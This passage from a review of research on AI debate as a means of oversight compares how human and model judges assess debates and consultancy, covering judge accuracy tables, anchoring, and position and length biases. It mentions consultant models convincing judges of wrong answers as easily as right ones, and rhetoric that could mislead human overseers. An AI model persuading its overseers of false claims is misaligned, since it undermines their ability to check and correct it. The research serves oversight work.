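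Kenton and colleagues caution that consultancy is easy to beat because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half of the time. They also note that their study didn't train any debaters, although training is a main reason for interest in debate. They suspect the judge models had much more practice answering questions than judging debates, and suggest studies with human judges for comparison. If their suspicion is right, the weak results may reflect a limitation of the models, and people might have gained more from the same debates.

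In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) examined when debate helps a model judge. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model that could see the whole problem judged whether the solution was correct. They measured the judge's performance by macro-F1, which averages how well it identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones.

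Adding the critic raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of models and made no clear difference in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions and the judge checked its objections. In the other two pairings, the judges, which had 4 billion and 20 billion parameters, checked solutions much less often when there was a critic and took its disagreement as evidence in itself.

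Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and the study had no human judges. But it shows that the choice of judge can decide whether debate appears to work. If people check objections more carefully than a 4-billion-parameter model does, an experiment with that model would underestimate how well debate works with human judges.

### When debate helped people more than most models

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model judges on questions that involved no hidden text. The debates concerned little-known scientific and technical developments, such as supersonic aircraft and "mirror life". Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and each person judged one debate. About half of the participants began with a false general belief about the topic.

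People's accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after debate, while consultancy left it at about 50%. The models' results varied:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 with an assigned belief | 52% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with an assigned belief | 52% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with an assigned belief | 50% | 60% |

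The models without assigned beliefs answered most questions correctly at the start, so they had less room to improve than people did. The last three rows are a fairer comparison because the researchers instructed those models to hold a true or false belief about the topic, which lowered their initial accuracy to about 50%.

The paper's title overstates these results. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 10 percentage points and GPT-4o gained 7 under the same conditions. People gained 16, but that was a rise from 38 to 53 right answers from 92 people, so the true human gain could easily have been as small as Gemini's. The evidence about small models is more consistent. Debate did not significantly improve any of the three open models, which had 4 to 8 billion parameters, and it erased Gemma's initial advantage over guessing.

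Majority voting also produced different results for people and models. When Carro and colleagues combined people's judgements by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43% before debate to 63% after it. With three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy rose only from 51% to 54%, an increase that could be due to chance. Running one model several times is therefore a poor substitute for a panel of people.

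### Agreement with human raters by model size

Judging a debate requires some sense of what makes a good argument, and very small models resemble people least at this task. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) had 23 models rate 631 speeches on controversial topics from 1 to 5. Fifteen people had already rated each speech. Larger models generally agreed more with people. Agreement jumped noticeably at about 7 billion parameters, and models below that size consistently agreed less.

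Above that size, the results depended on the measure. On a version of kappa that compares the scores themselves, Qwen2.5-72B agreed with individual people more than people agreed with each other. But the 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models also had higher kappas than GPT-4o, which is far more capable. Similarly, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had a higher kappa than the 70-billion-parameter version, although the larger model ranked the speeches more like people did.

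The two measures diverge because stronger models tend to rank speeches as people do but give lower scores. Qwen2.5-72B scored speeches by human experts at about 4, as people did, but scored those written by the much older GPT-2 at about 1.5, almost two points below the human average. Harsh scoring would do little harm in a debate, where the judge only has to choose a side. It would matter more if the judge scored one AI's argument and the experimenter accepted every argument above a fixed score.

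These ratings measure how good a speech is, and a good speech can defend a false claim. A model that rates speeches as people do might also be misled by the same rhetoric, in which case it could help test whether rhetoric misleads human overseers. But Sternlicht and colleagues didn't test whether people and models accept the same false claims.

### Human weaknesses that a model may not reproduce

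People who see an AI's answer before they form their own often anchor on it. *Confirmation bias* reports an experiment in which 106 freelancers answered 48 difficult questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They saw GPT-4's answer to each question, knowing it was usually but not always right, and then researched the question online. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. After their research, participants were more confident in its answers, even the wrong ones. This also happened in a group offered $15 for each right answer.

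Participants averaged about 74%, almost the same as GPT-4. Another ten people, who did the research without any AI, averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points compared with 4 to 6 in the groups that saw GPT-4's answers. The two best people without AI scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the pattern is what one would expect if the AI's answer pulled good and bad judges towards the same result.

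Anchoring also leads people to repeat some of the AI's errors. The earlier example of a person who caught 90 of a strong model's 100 errors assumed that the person's mistakes were unrelated to the model's. That assumption is more plausible when the person answers before seeing the model's answer than when they review it.

Showing people both sides may weaken the effect. In another experiment from the same paper, 192 people questioned GPT-3.5 about similar problems. Those who had first read arguments for both answers moved less towards the model's answer and were more accurate when it was wrong, although their overall accuracy was not significantly higher.

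Model judges also defer to other models. When Kenton and colleagues let a consultant model choose which answer to defend, it convinced the judges as easily when it chose the wrong answer as when it chose the correct one. A small model may therefore share this human weakness to some extent, but none of these studies measures whether people and models defer equally on the same questions.

Prior beliefs are harder to reproduce in models. In the COVID-19 study by Rahman and colleagues, consultancy lowered the accuracy of people with mainstream views from 63% to 56% but raised that of sceptics from 59% to 64%. Debate raised both groups' accuracy by about 7 points. Writing a false belief into a model's instructions can affect its answers much more than the sceptics' beliefs affected theirs. When Carro and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 false beliefs, it was right only 13% of the time before debate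 and 8% afterwards, whereas the sceptics were right 62% of the time before debate. The two studies used different questions, but a person with a mistaken outlook can still judge many specific claims correctly.

People also get tired and distracted. None of these studies measured fatigue, but Khan and colleagues read the transcripts of every debate that people misjudged. In 25% of them, the judge had misread something or overlooked key evidence, and in 4% the judge had chosen the wrong answer by accident. A model doesn't tire, so it would be unlikely to reproduce lapses caused by fatigue. In 67% of the misjudged debates, the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations. A model judge would see the same quotations, so it might share more of these errors.

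### Model weaknesses that people may not share

Models sometimes prefer an answer because of its position. In the reading experiment, swapping the order of the two answers changed some models' verdicts, even though the arguments stayed the same. GPT-3.5-Turbo had the strongest bias, while GPT-4-Turbo's was about as weak as that of people reading debates. If weaker models generally have more of this bias, it is a particular concern with small judges.

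Experimenters can run each debate in both orders and average the results, as Khan and colleagues did. This corrects the average accuracy, but each verdict may still depend on the order, which matters if a strong model trains on those verdicts.

Models can also prefer longer arguments. When Khan and colleagues told debaters to write 100, 200 or 300 words, those with more words won more often before a GPT-4-Turbo judge, so the team limited the length of arguments in its main experiments. People may share this bias. Of the 16 human judges who answered a questionnaire, 56% found longer arguments easier to judge, but that doesn't show whether they would side with the longer of two arguments.
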